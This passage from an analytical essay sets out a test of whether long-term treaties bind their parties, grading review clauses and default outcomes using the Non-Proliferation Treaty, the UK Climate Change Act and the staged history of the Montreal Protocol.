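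Entrapment therefore seems to depend on four conditions: somebody must lose from a breach and know it, they must be able to organise or sue without being suppressed, they must be able to see the breach, and the text must be definite enough to quote. The German climate case met these conditions unusually well, since young people could point to published emission limits and an independent court could apply the constitution's general wording. The Soviet nuclear pledge met almost none, because the plans were secret and no Soviet citizen could have challenged them.

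Promises about distant harms are especially weak because most of the people a breach would hurt are not yet alive to complain, so others have to act for them. An assessor should look for people who can already do so, and should not give credit for the possibility that they will appear later. Nor should an assessor give credit for the hope that the parties will strengthen a weak agreement themselves.

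### The test and its grades

An assessor should ask whether the burden of making the promise would have deterred a party that intended to break it. The answer can vary between parties to the same treaty, so the assessor should grade each party separately.

The assessor should list what the party had to give up before or on signing, and what it would lose by breaking its word, then compare the total with the benefit of being believed. Nobody can put exact figures on these, but the assessor can often tell when a loss is close to zero or would be the same for a sincere and an insincere party.

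- **Clear:** the party has already done something that an insincere party would have avoided, or it faces a loss on breach that would outweigh the credit it gained by promising. A country that removed its payment restrictions in order to accept Article VIII earns this grade. So does Gorbachev's withdrawal, once the divisions had left.
- **Mixed:** the promise was cheap to make, but people with the independence and legal standing to enforce it are already active. A human rights treaty ratified by a country with independent courts belongs here. So does a promise with a real cost that is small beside the applause, or that falls equally on sincere and insincere parties.
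- **Warning:** an insincere party could have made the promise as cheaply as a sincere one, and nobody is in a position to hold it to its words. The Soviet pledge of 1982 gets this grade, as does ratification of the torture convention by a government that controls its courts and jails its critics. The Soviet signature at Helsinki would also have earned a warning in 1975. That grade would have been right about the leaders' intentions, but it would have missed what the dissidents later made of the text.

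## Reviews that cannot change anything

Many long-term agreements provide for a review after a few years. A government that wants to solve the problem has good reason to ask for one, because nobody knows in advance how bad the problem will become or how much it will cost to fix. It will also want the review to be able to tighten everyone's obligations. A government that wants only the credit can welcome reviews too, since each one brings a conference and a report, as long as they don't require it to do more. The existence of a review is therefore weak evidence of commitment, but reviews that can't change anyone's obligations should be more common among shadow solutions than among genuine commitments.

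An assessor can check for this by listing the possible findings of a review and what each would require the parties to do. If the requirements are the same for reassuring and alarming findings, the review cannot change the parties' obligations, however careful it is.

Resistance to a powerful review can be a misleading sign, because a sincere government may also resist if it fears unknown future duties. Refusal is stronger evidence of a shadow solution when the treaty limits what a review can require, for example to a further cut of 10 per cent each time.

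### The parts of a review

Suppose an upstream country may discharge 100 tonnes of phosphorus a year into a lake that it shares with a downstream country. Phosphorus feeds algae, which kill fish. The treaty provides for a review of the limit, and the review needs six parts:

- **Trigger:** what starts the review, either a calendar date or an event, such as phosphorus in the lake passing a set level. (AI companies' capability thresholds are triggers of the second kind.) If the review starts only when both governments ask for it, they can wait for a wet year, when the lake looks clean.
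- **Date:** the deadline for a result. Without one, the review can open on time and continue for a decade while the limit stays at 100.
- **Independent information:** measurements by somebody neither government controls. If the upstream country measures its own discharge, it can report 99 tonnes every year and the review will find that the treaty works.
- **Decision rule:** who has to agree before the limit changes. Without a rule, delegates can hear the evidence and go home. A rule that requires everyone's consent gives the polluter a veto, which is why the Montreal Protocol's members can adjust its phase-out dates by majority vote.
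- **Default outcome:** what happens to the limit if the review ends without a decision. If the text doesn't provide for this, the old limit usually continues, and a country that likes it only has to prevent a decision.
- **Duty to act:** what each party must do about the result. Without this duty, the review can conclude that the lake needs a limit of 60 tonnes and the upstream country can carry on as before. The Paris Agreement's five-yearly stocktake has this gap, because it assesses only collective progress.

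### What happens when nobody agrees

The default matters most because it applies whenever the parties disagree, and parties to a costly agreement often do. Suppose the upstream country would discharge 140 tonnes without a limit, the downstream country wants a limit of 60, and both must consent to any change.

| If they cannot agree, the limit | Discharge if talks fail | Who blocks a change | Result |
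|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses | 140 | Upstream blocks any new limit | 140 |
| Stays as it is | 100 | Upstream blocks any cut, downstream any increase | 100 |
| Tightens to 60 | 60 | Downstream blocks anything looser | 60 |

The countries have the same preferences and the same veto in every row, but the result is always the default. Whoever drafts the clause that sets the default largely decides the review's outcome years in advance.

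Money can sometimes break the deadlock. If each tonne costs the upstream country $1 million to cut and the cut is worth $2 million to people downstream, reducing pollution from 100 to 60 tonnes costs $40 million and brings $80 million in benefits. A payment of $60 million would leave both sides better off. But suppose three-quarters of the benefit goes to people who are not yet born. A downstream government that counts only its living citizens then values the cut at $20 million and won't offer enough to cover the $40 million cost. Because future beneficiaries can't pay the difference, the default is especially likely to prevail on long-term problems.

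A default that tightens automatically has its own weaknesses. In 2011 the United States Congress gave a committee of twelve members a few months to agree on ways to reduce the federal deficit, and scheduled about $1.2 trillion of automatic cuts over the next decade in case they failed. The committee did not agree, and the cuts began in March 2013. The default produced savings that the negotiators could not agree on, but Congress then eased the limits in four separate laws. Automatic tightening can also impose burdens that new evidence no longer justifies. A sensible clause would let an independent body suspend the next step if the problem turned out to be smaller than expected.

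A lapse helps the upstream country in this example because that country would be happy without a treaty. If the party resisting change would suffer most from a lapse, the threat of a lapse weakens that party's position. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had some leverage of this kind until 1995.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, who review it every five years, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and international inspectors check their nuclear plants. Article VI obliges every member "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. That duty falls mainly on the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, Britain, France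 and China. The article sets no numerical targets and no deadline beyond "an early date".

The treaty's first term was 25 years. In 1995 members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The nuclear powers badly wanted it to continue and needed other members' votes. Indonesia and several other states proposed a series of 25-year terms, which would have given members the same opportunity again in 2020. Instead the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. It did so without a vote because a majority clearly favoured the extension. In return, members without nuclear weapons got a set of disarmament principles, a promise of stronger reviews and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

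After that decision, the nuclear powers no longer risked anything if a review failed. The other members' promise not to acquire weapons was now permanent, and Article VI was as vague as before. A fixed term would not have forced anyone to disarm. Many members without nuclear weapons feared a neighbour's bomb, so they could not convincingly threaten to let the treaty lapse. But under a fixed term they could have offered a short renewal and asked to see results before the next one.

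Even successful reviews have had little effect on disarmament. In 2000 all members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the five nuclear powers, agreed on thirteen practical steps. These included bringing the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests into effect, negotiating a ban on producing material for bombs within five years, and preserving a 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The test ban has still not taken effect, governments have not begun substantive negotiations on bomb material, and the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002. At the 2005 conference the United States would not reaffirm the steps, and members reached no agreement.

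In 2010 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament, and on a 2012 conference about a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The conference didn't take place as planned. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was also signed in 2010 and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

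The three most recent NPT reviews ended without agreement, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it. Iran also wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward for a decision. He then asked members to agree at least on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament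 looks even further away* (2026). The next review is due in 2031.

The quarrel over Iran blocked an agreement that would have required little of the nuclear powers. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, despite their other disputes. The final version called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". It would also have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Its most useful provision would have had members discuss the nuclear powers' national reports with them in person in 2031. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine had already hidden wide disappointment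 with weak drafts in 2015 and 2022.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 now, but the cuts have not kept to the reviews' schedule. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow, and much of it came in the years after the 1990 review, which also ended without agreement.

### The UK Climate Change Act

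Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008* has a much stronger default. A minister must set a limit on national emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period and keep within it. Parliament approves each budget years ahead. The sixth, for 2033 to 2037, became law in 2021. If ministers and their critics can't agree on what to do, the falling limits remain law. A minister who exceeds a limit must propose how to make up the excess in later periods.

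The information comes from the Climate Change Committee, an independent expert body that reports on progress to Parliament every summer. Under the part of the Act headed *The Committee on Climate Change*, the minister must respond by 15 October but can extend that deadline by order. In 2023 the minister extended it to the end of October.

A legal duty to respond to a review is weak on its own. In 2019 the government met its duty to reply to the Committee on Climate Change without settling how it would cut emissions. *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (2019) quotes the committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, as saying that the government had "a plan for a plan".

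The courts could enforce two other duties. The minister must prepare policies that will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets, and must explain them in a report to Parliament. The campaign groups Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project used these duties to challenge the government twice.

In July 2022 Friends of the Earth won its case against the government's 2021 Net Zero Strategy. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver 95 per cent of the reductions needed for the sixth carbon budget. The High Court's *FoE v BEIS summary* (2022) explains that this shortfall was not itself unlawful, because a minister may rely partly on judgement. But the minister approved the strategy without knowing how much each policy would contribute or which ones would fill the gap, and the report to Parliament did not mention the gap. The judge ordered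 a new report by the end of March 2023.

The government produced one on the last permitted day, and the same groups challenged it. To stay within the sixth budget's limit of 965 million tonnes, the country needed new policies to save 993 million tonnes over the five years. Officials told the minister that the policies they could quantify would deliver 97 per cent of this if every policy worked in full. In the High Court's *Friends of the Earth and Ors v SSDESNZ* (2024), Mr Justice Sheldon found that the minister had assumed they all would, which the government's lawyer accepted was untrue, and that the decision was therefore irrational in law. The minister also had no way of working out which policies would fall short, or by how much.

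The assumption mattered because emissions would exceed the limit by about 126 million tonnes, or 13 per cent, if the policies delivered only nine-tenths of the expected savings.

The court did not rule that either plan was too weak. Sheldon said that judges should review such forecasts only lightly, and that Parliament, advised by the committee, was the proper place to scrutinise them. Both rulings made the government redo its analysis and show more of its reasoning, but neither proves that emissions fell as a result. Britain had beaten its first budget by 36 million tonnes and its second by 384 million, so the limits had put little pressure on ministers until the much stricter sixth budget.

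After the 2024 ruling, the government had 12 months to write another plan, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court finds the UK's Carbon Budget Delivery Plan Unlawful* (2024). The Climate Litigation Database's *R(Friends of the Earth Ltd) v Secretary of State* gives the eventual deadline as October 2025, and the government published a revised plan that month. The Act's timetable was still being followed in June 2026, when the House of Commons approved a seventh carbon budget. Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* reports that this budget requires an 87 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2040, in line with the committee's advice.

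The larger threat is repeal, because a strong default can stop ministers from ignoring a review, but a new parliamentary majority can still remove that default. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to abolish the Act if they won a majority, as Ward (2025) describes in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. They later voted against the seventh budget, as did Reform UK. One of their MPs, Andrew Bowie, was due to propose repeal in the Commons on 2 September 2026. The party dropped the plan the night before, according to Heylings, a Liberal Democrat opponent, in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*.

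### Can a review without force still work?

Defenders of weaker reviews argue that such reviews provide information, embarrass governments that fall behind, and train officials who can later do more. Gardiner reports a version of this argument for the Paris Agreement, in which public pledges shame the laggards and start a race to the top. He replies that the Agreement requires its compliance process to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", which seems to rule out shaming.

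Foreign bribery is a better example for defenders of such reviews. Members of the OECD's 1997 convention against it inspect one another's laws and publish the results, but they cannot fine one another. In 2008 they condemned Britain for failing to modernise its bribery laws, two years after it had dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Parliament passed a strict new law in 2010. Embarrassment may not have been the only cause, because the reviewers had warned that foreign partners might need to check British companies more closely, and the government's own law reform advisers had also recommended a new law.

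Expertise can also matter, as it did when European negotiators used shared research to set the 1994 sulphur limits. However, Hoffman and colleagues compared treaties and found no sign that transparency or oversight alone improved results, although they did not examine reviews separately.

A change in conduct is evidence that a review works if it follows the review and the party had not already planned it. This is fairly easy to test when countries are reviewed in rotation. Suppose 40 countries have a weakness in their laws and reviewers examine ten of them each year, in an order fixed in advance. If 30 per cent of the countries reviewed this year correct the weakness within twelve months, and only 10 per cent of those still waiting do so, the review probably made a difference. If both groups change at the same rate, something else is responsible. Improvements made just before a country's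 turn should count too, since the country may be preparing for the inspection. A new committee or a longer report should not count unless somebody uses it to change a policy.

To judge expertise, an assessor should look for measurements that did not exist before the review and later rules that depend on them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does poorly on disarmament by this standard. After more than fifty years of reviews, the nuclear powers were still removing specific commitments from the draft in 2026.

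### The test and its grades

The assessor should ask whether any finding would change what a party must do even if that party objected. If none would, the assessor should ask what happens when the review ends without a decision, and whether past reviews have changed anyone's conduct.

- **Clear:** independent information arrives by a fixed date, and an unwelcome finding either changes the obligations without the consent of the party it burdens or leaves in force a demanding duty that outsiders can enforce. The UK Climate Change Act earns this grade because of its falling limits and the courts' willingness to reject unlawful plans. The minister's duty to answer the committee would be graded mixed on its own.
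- **Mixed:** the review can't change the obligations, but it publishes independent findings about each party, and some parties have changed course after criticism. The OECD's bribery reviews belong here. So does a review that could tighten the obligations but has no deadline.
- **Warning:** a party can block the result or ignore it, and the default leaves a weak duty as it was. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's reviews of disarmament get this grade, including the successful ones of 2000 and 2010, because members could agree on a step and then fail to take it without any change in their obligations.

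## The Montreal Protocol scored stage by stage

The ozone layer, mostly 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Less ozone means more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, would destroy ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam because they were cheap, non-toxic and almost inert. Because CFCs react with so little, they last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up and then reacts with another ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy many thousands of them.

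CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and CFC-12 for about a hundred, so a tonne released in 1987 will still be damaging ozone in the 2080s. As with climate change, the benefits of emitting come first, and the harm comes later and crosses borders. Yet the ozone layer is recovering. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the expected dates of return to 1980 levels as about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

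If the five warning signs are valid, they should be mostly absent from a regime with this record. Governments built the regime in stages, so an assessor can grade it at each one. Assessors who know the outcome will be tempted to grade generously. To limit this bias, each grade below rests on a clause or measurement available at the time. Grades up to 1992 cover the industrial countries, which used most of the world's CFCs, and grades from 2018 cover all parties.

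| Stage | Burdens on successors | Vague or easy targets | Verification and enforcement | Promises that cost nothing | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985: Vienna Convention | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| 1987: Montreal Protocol | Mixed | Clear | Warning | Mixed | Clear |
| 1990–92: London and Copenhagen | Clear | Clear | Mixed | Clear | Clear |
| 2018: unexpected CFC-11 | Clear | Clear | Mixed | Clear | Clear |
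| November 2026 | Clear | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

### 1985: the Vienna Convention

In March 1985 about twenty governments and the European Community signed a convention in Vienna, promising "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment from damage to the ozone layer. They would act "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". No government had to restrict any chemical by any date, and there was no penalty for doing nothing. The parties could adopt protocols later, but a protocol would bind only the countries that ratified it.

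The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted more, and proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in most spray cans, which several of them had already imposed at home. The European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, proposed a cap on production capacity instead. Each side's proposal would have cost its own industry little. They could not agree, and settled for a resolution to resume talks and to adopt a protocol in 1987 if possible.

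The convention gets five warnings. That score is correct for the instrument itself, because signing it did not require anyone to behave differently. It would have been badly wrong as a forecast of the regime, though, since a treaty with real limits followed thirty months later.

The date in the resolution and the duty to cooperate in research and in measuring the atmosphere pointed the other way. The duty looked harmless in 1985 but mattered a great deal in 2018. Neither feature would have changed a grade, because the resolution was not binding and governments often offer research cooperation when they want to put off a decision. Two months after the signing, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring, which nobody could have predicted from the text.

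### 1987: the protocol as signed

About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, chemicals used to put out fires. For CFCs, industrial countries had to do the following:

- hold consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989,
- cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993,
- cut it to 50 per cent from July 1998.

Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Halons would be frozen in 1992.

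These duties were exact, and they were measured against the year before signing, so countries got no credit for cuts made since an earlier peak. CFC production had been growing since the early 1980s, and halving it went far beyond any law then in force. The industrial countries therefore score "clear" on the indicator for vague and easy targets.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay every step for ten years, provided they stayed under that figure. India and China together had about 1.9 billion people, so they could have used some 570,000 tonnes a year within the rules. That was about half of what the whole world used in 1986 and many times their own consumption. The interim limit would have been scored as a warning for these two countries, but neither signed.

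The schedule gets a mixed grade, partly because it was somewhat backloaded. Suppose that without a treaty demand would have grown by 3 per cent a year from 100 units in 1986. By 1992 it would have reached 119, so the freeze required a reduction of 19. By 1998 it would have reached 143, so the final step required a reduction of 93. The governments of 1987 therefore took on about a fifth of the reduction in their first five years, when an even schedule would have given them nearly half. They had a good reason for the delay, and outsiders could check it. Producers needed time to develop substitutes and test them for toxicity, and Du Pont, the world's largest CFC maker, had said in 1986 that this would take about five years. The protection against cancellation was weaker. A country could not withdraw until it had been bound for four years, but a large enough majority could call off the 1998 step.

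The protocol gets a warning on verification because each government reported its own production, imports and exports, and nobody checked the figures. Scientists could measure the total amount of CFCs in the air but could not confidently trace it to a country. In 1987 there was also no procedure for dealing with breaches, because the text left that to the parties' first meeting. The protocol did require parties to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of its taking effect, and later to stop importing goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. These trade limits put pressure on countries that stayed out, but they did not apply to a member that quietly exceeded its quota, so they did little for enforcement in the sense used here.

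The trade limits also made a signature less informative. A government that had no intention of cutting anything still had a reason to join, because its exporters might lose customers if it did not. In the terms of the signalling test, the limits raised the benefit of joining for sincere and insincere governments alike. But in the United States the treaty would become domestic regulation, and an environmental group that had already sued the government over CFCs could sue again. The European Community could also take its own members to court. The promise is graded mixed because it was weak evidence of intent but could be enforced in these places.

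The review clause was the strongest part. Expert panels would assess the science, technology and economics at least every four years from 1990. The parties could then tighten the cuts, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Six months after official notice, the change bound every party, including those that had voted against it. If the parties agreed on nothing, the cuts already scheduled went ahead. The clause clearly passes every part of the test, although adding new chemicals required a formal amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

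So a regime that went on to succeed began with one clear warning sign, the lack of independent verification, and two partial ones. If its start is dated to the Vienna Convention, it had all five. The 1987 text would also have failed the adequacy test. American government scientists estimated that emissions had to fall by about 85 per cent at once just to stop the amount of CFC-12 in the air from rising, while the treaty required a cut of half in eleven years. A critic in 1987 could have cited that figure to call the treaty a shadow solution. But the critic would have had to explain why governments accepted the review clause, since those that wanted only a weak agreement had little reason to let a majority strengthen it.

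### Did governments need the treaty to make the first cuts?

A clear grade on targets means that the protocol required more than the parties would have done anyway. Economists have disputed that this was true of its first years.

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, examined cuts in CFC emissions by about sixty countries between 1986 and 1989. Many had already cut well beyond the protocol's first legal limit, which took effect only in mid-1989. In Murdoch and Sandler's model, countries don't coordinate. Each takes the others' actions as given and protects the ozone layer until further protection would cost it more than it gains. Richer countries value protection more and can afford more of it, so they should cut more. The data fitted this pattern, and the two concluded that the protocol may have formalized reductions that governments were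 already prepared to make.

In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good? Another Look at CFC Emissions and the Montreal Protocol*, Ulrich Wagner (2009) re-examined the national emissions figures. Many were estimates that the compilers had used to fill gaps, and he traced the earlier result to these estimates.

Suppose a region of two countries emitted 900 tonnes in 1986 and 600 tonnes in 1989, and nobody knows how much each country emitted. One country has twice the income of the other, so a compiler assigns it two-thirds of the total in each year. In the compiled data, the richer country falls from 600 to 400 tonnes and the poorer one from 300 to 200. The richer country seems to have cut twice as much, even if the poorer one made the whole reduction. An economist who then tests whether income explains the cuts will find that it does, because the compiler used income to divide the emissions.

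Murdoch and Sandler replied in the same journal, but the exchange did not settle the matter. Wagner's criticism removes much of the support for the claim that the cuts were uncoordinated. It is not evidence that the treaty caused the cuts, since countries with good data may also have acted for their own reasons.

If producers expect a future limit to be a percentage of this year's output, they have a reason to produce more this year. Governments had been discussing CFC controls since Vienna, and the base year turned out to be 1986. A third study, *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2005), tested the production records for this effect and reported signs that producers had raised output beforehand. If so, the first targets were slightly easier to meet than they looked, and part of the early "reduction" was a return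 to normal. The effect on the later steps is modest. If firms had raised output in 1986 from 100 units to 105, a 50 per cent cut would allow 52.5 units instead of 50.

All of this applies only to the first few years. Replacing spray cans was the cheapest way to cut CFC use, and it would not be surprising if self-interest was enough to explain it. Cutting CFCs from refrigerators, foams and the cleaning of electronic parts was harder. As in the Helsinki sulphur case, the timing also makes the motive unclear. Governments were negotiating from 1985 and signed in 1987, so cuts in 1988 could have been voluntary or could have been preparation for the expected limit. Du Pont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, six months after the signing and days after a scientific panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere. Either the signing or the panel's report could have prompted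 the decision.

Evidence that nobody had in 1987 makes the depth of that year's targets less certain than the "clear" grade suggests, and a cautious assessor might lower the grade to "mixed."

### 1990 to 1992: phase-out, money and a procedure

The parties used their review clause at the first opportunity. In London in June 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought that forward to the start of 1996 for industrial countries, and set the end of most halon production there for the start of 1994. They also added other chemicals by amendment, including two common solvents and the HCFCs, which many firms were using as temporary substitutes for CFCs.

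The grades for baseline and timing are both clear. A complete phase-out settles the dispute about baselines, because production falls to zero whatever the starting figure. It also brought the burden forward. The ministers who met in Copenhagen had a little over three years to end production, well within the period when many of them would still be accountable.

The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing ones. Its first budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million available if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Paying into the fund is better evidence of commitment than a promise, because an insincere government would rather avoid paying, but the sums were small for rich countries. Industry's investments were stronger evidence. Companies had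 begun closing CFC plants and building new ones for substitutes, and a government that later changed its mind would have had to fight the firms that had made those investments.

For recipient countries, by contrast, the money makes signing weaker evidence of commitment, because a government may sign for the payment. The Fund dealt with this by paying for specific projects at individual plants, so a recipient that did not carry them out risked losing the next instalment.

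The regime's enforcement score improved only to mixed. In 1992 the parties adopted the missing non-compliance procedure. A ten-member committee hears reports of breaches and makes recommendations, and the possible responses range from assistance to suspending a party's rights under the protocol, including its trading rights. But governments still supplied their own data.

The procedure had a serious test in 1995, when Russia said it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals to a few former Soviet neighbours, and donors tied money for converting its factories to progress that the committee could check. Russia closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000, about five years late. Chayes and Chayes can credit the money, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom can credit the export limits. Because Russia was subject to both at once, the case doesn't show which led to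 the closures.

Individuals found it easier to cheat than governments did. By the mid-1990s smugglers were bringing large quantities of CFCs into the United States, where a tax and the approaching ban had raised the price of the legal product.

### Was ozone an easy problem?

If almost every government stood to gain from phasing out CFCs, weak enforcement was enough, because under the deterrence condition a party with little to gain from a breach needs little to deter it. The protocol's success would then be a poor guide to harder problems.

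The best-known statement of this view is legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). It cites estimates made by the US Environmental Protection Agency in the late 1980s, which put the protocol's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefit at $3,575 billion in 1985 dollars. Most of the benefit came from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century. If the United States had acted alone, the cost would have been the same and the benefit $1,363 billion. For the Kyoto Protocol, Sunstein cited a cost to the country of $325 billion and a benefit of $12 billion. Judging by these estimates, the United States joined one treaty and left the other because of the costs and benefits to itself.

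Most of the $3,575 billion goes to people who had not been born in 1987, and Gardiner's complaint is that governments ignore such people. The figures still count against him because the cost was so low. A generation that counted only its own benefits would break even if it received 0.6 per cent of the total, or 1.5 per cent if the country acted alone. People who were middle-aged in 1987 very likely received at least that much, since without controls they could expect to live under a thinner ozone layer within twenty years. The treaty solved both the stewardship and generational versions of the problem with the same measures.

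It also came close to solving the elite version. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of Du Pont's sales and had become a low-profit commodity that any chemical firm could make. The substitutes were new, patentable and more expensive. A company with a strong research department had less to fear from a worldwide rule, which would force its competitors and customers to switch too, than from a national one. In September 1986 the main American association of CFC producers and users backed international limits.

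This argument should not be pushed too far, because nobody in 1987 could be sure that the costs would stay low, and the substitutes existed mainly in laboratories. Du Pont had largely shelved its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when regulation seemed likely. So the treaty helped create the conditions that later made it look easy. Britain and France shared the same atmosphere and also had fair-skinned populations, yet they resisted deep cuts until 1987 and for some time afterwards, which suggests that self-interest was not enough. One answer is that their governments listened to chemical companies that were further behind on substitutes, which would mean that the elite version of the problem was harder to solve in Europe than in America.

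Whether the protocol was an easy case also depends on what it is compared with. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) modelled an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In their model, about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The simulation leaves out government responses, which would presumably have come well before then. Still, the low cost of removing a danger of that size does not make the agreement trivial.

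Elizabeth DeSombre, who studies international environmental politics, has used the ozone case to argue against Gardiner. Like climate change, ozone depletion is a global problem that spans generations, yet governments dealt with it. If those features made cooperation as hard as Gardiner's theory suggests, efforts to protect the ozone layer should have failed too.

The objection works against a loose version of the theory, in which any long-term global problem defeats governments. It does less damage to the model described at the start, in which each group harms its successors because it gains by doing so and does not bear the harm itself. With ozone, the gain from continuing to use CFCs was small and the people deciding would have suffered some of the harm, so the model would not predict failure. DeSombre does not think the treaty can be copied at will; she titled her earlier article on it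 *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol: Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular*. But her objection does establish that the long time lag alone explains little. The explanation has to include costs, which can change, as Moellendorf argues about cheap renewable energy. If clean power can replace fossil fuels as cheaply as the substitutes replaced CFCs, climate change will start to look more like the ozone problem.

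A single success cannot show how often the indicators err. But this one suggests that a warning about verification, like the one in 1987, should count for less when the parties have little to gain from cheating. Twice in the protocol's later history, somebody did have something to gain from cheating.

### 2018: somebody was making CFC-11

All parties were supposed to have ended CFC production by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA and his colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Leakage from old refrigerators and foam declines as the stock shrinks, so the most likely explanation was undeclared new production.

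The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached foam manufacturers in China and found that many were openly using CFC-11, which was cheap and made good foam. The legal alternative, an HCFC, was becoming scarcer and more expensive because the protocol was phasing it out too. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world are too far from any station.

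The protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel examined the affair separately in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). China meanwhile inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, and the emissions fell. In a briefing to the parties, EIA (2021) accepted that CFC-11 was declining again, but said the exact scale of the illegal emissions and the amount still held in foam and equipment remained unknown.

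This is the best evidence in the regime's history that outsiders can detect a breach without inspections or the consent of the country where it happens. The network that detected it was set up for scientific research, under the kind of cooperation governments had promised at Vienna when they could agree on nothing else. But detection took more than five years from the first rise in emissions, and half the source was never found. The parties asked China for information but did not formally declare it in breach. Any punishment fell on the factories, under Chinese law. The grade is mixed because outsiders could establish much of what happened, but the treaty itself imposed only slight consequences.

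The other four grades are clear. The duty was a total ban, with no baseline to dispute, and its deadlines had passed. Most producers had long since dismantled their plants. The review process delivered an unwelcome finding to a powerful party, which then acted on it. The five grades together make it easier to tell a sound regime that had a bad surprise from a hollow one than the enforcement grade alone would.

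### November 2026: gases nobody reports

Much of the work under the treaty now concerns HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs. They do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, industrial countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries must cut them by 80 per cent by 2045 or 85 per cent by 2047. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, reports that nearly all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

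The schedule is clear. Industrial countries must cut HFCs by 70 per cent by 2029, ten years after their cuts began. Poorer countries start later because the richer ones went first.

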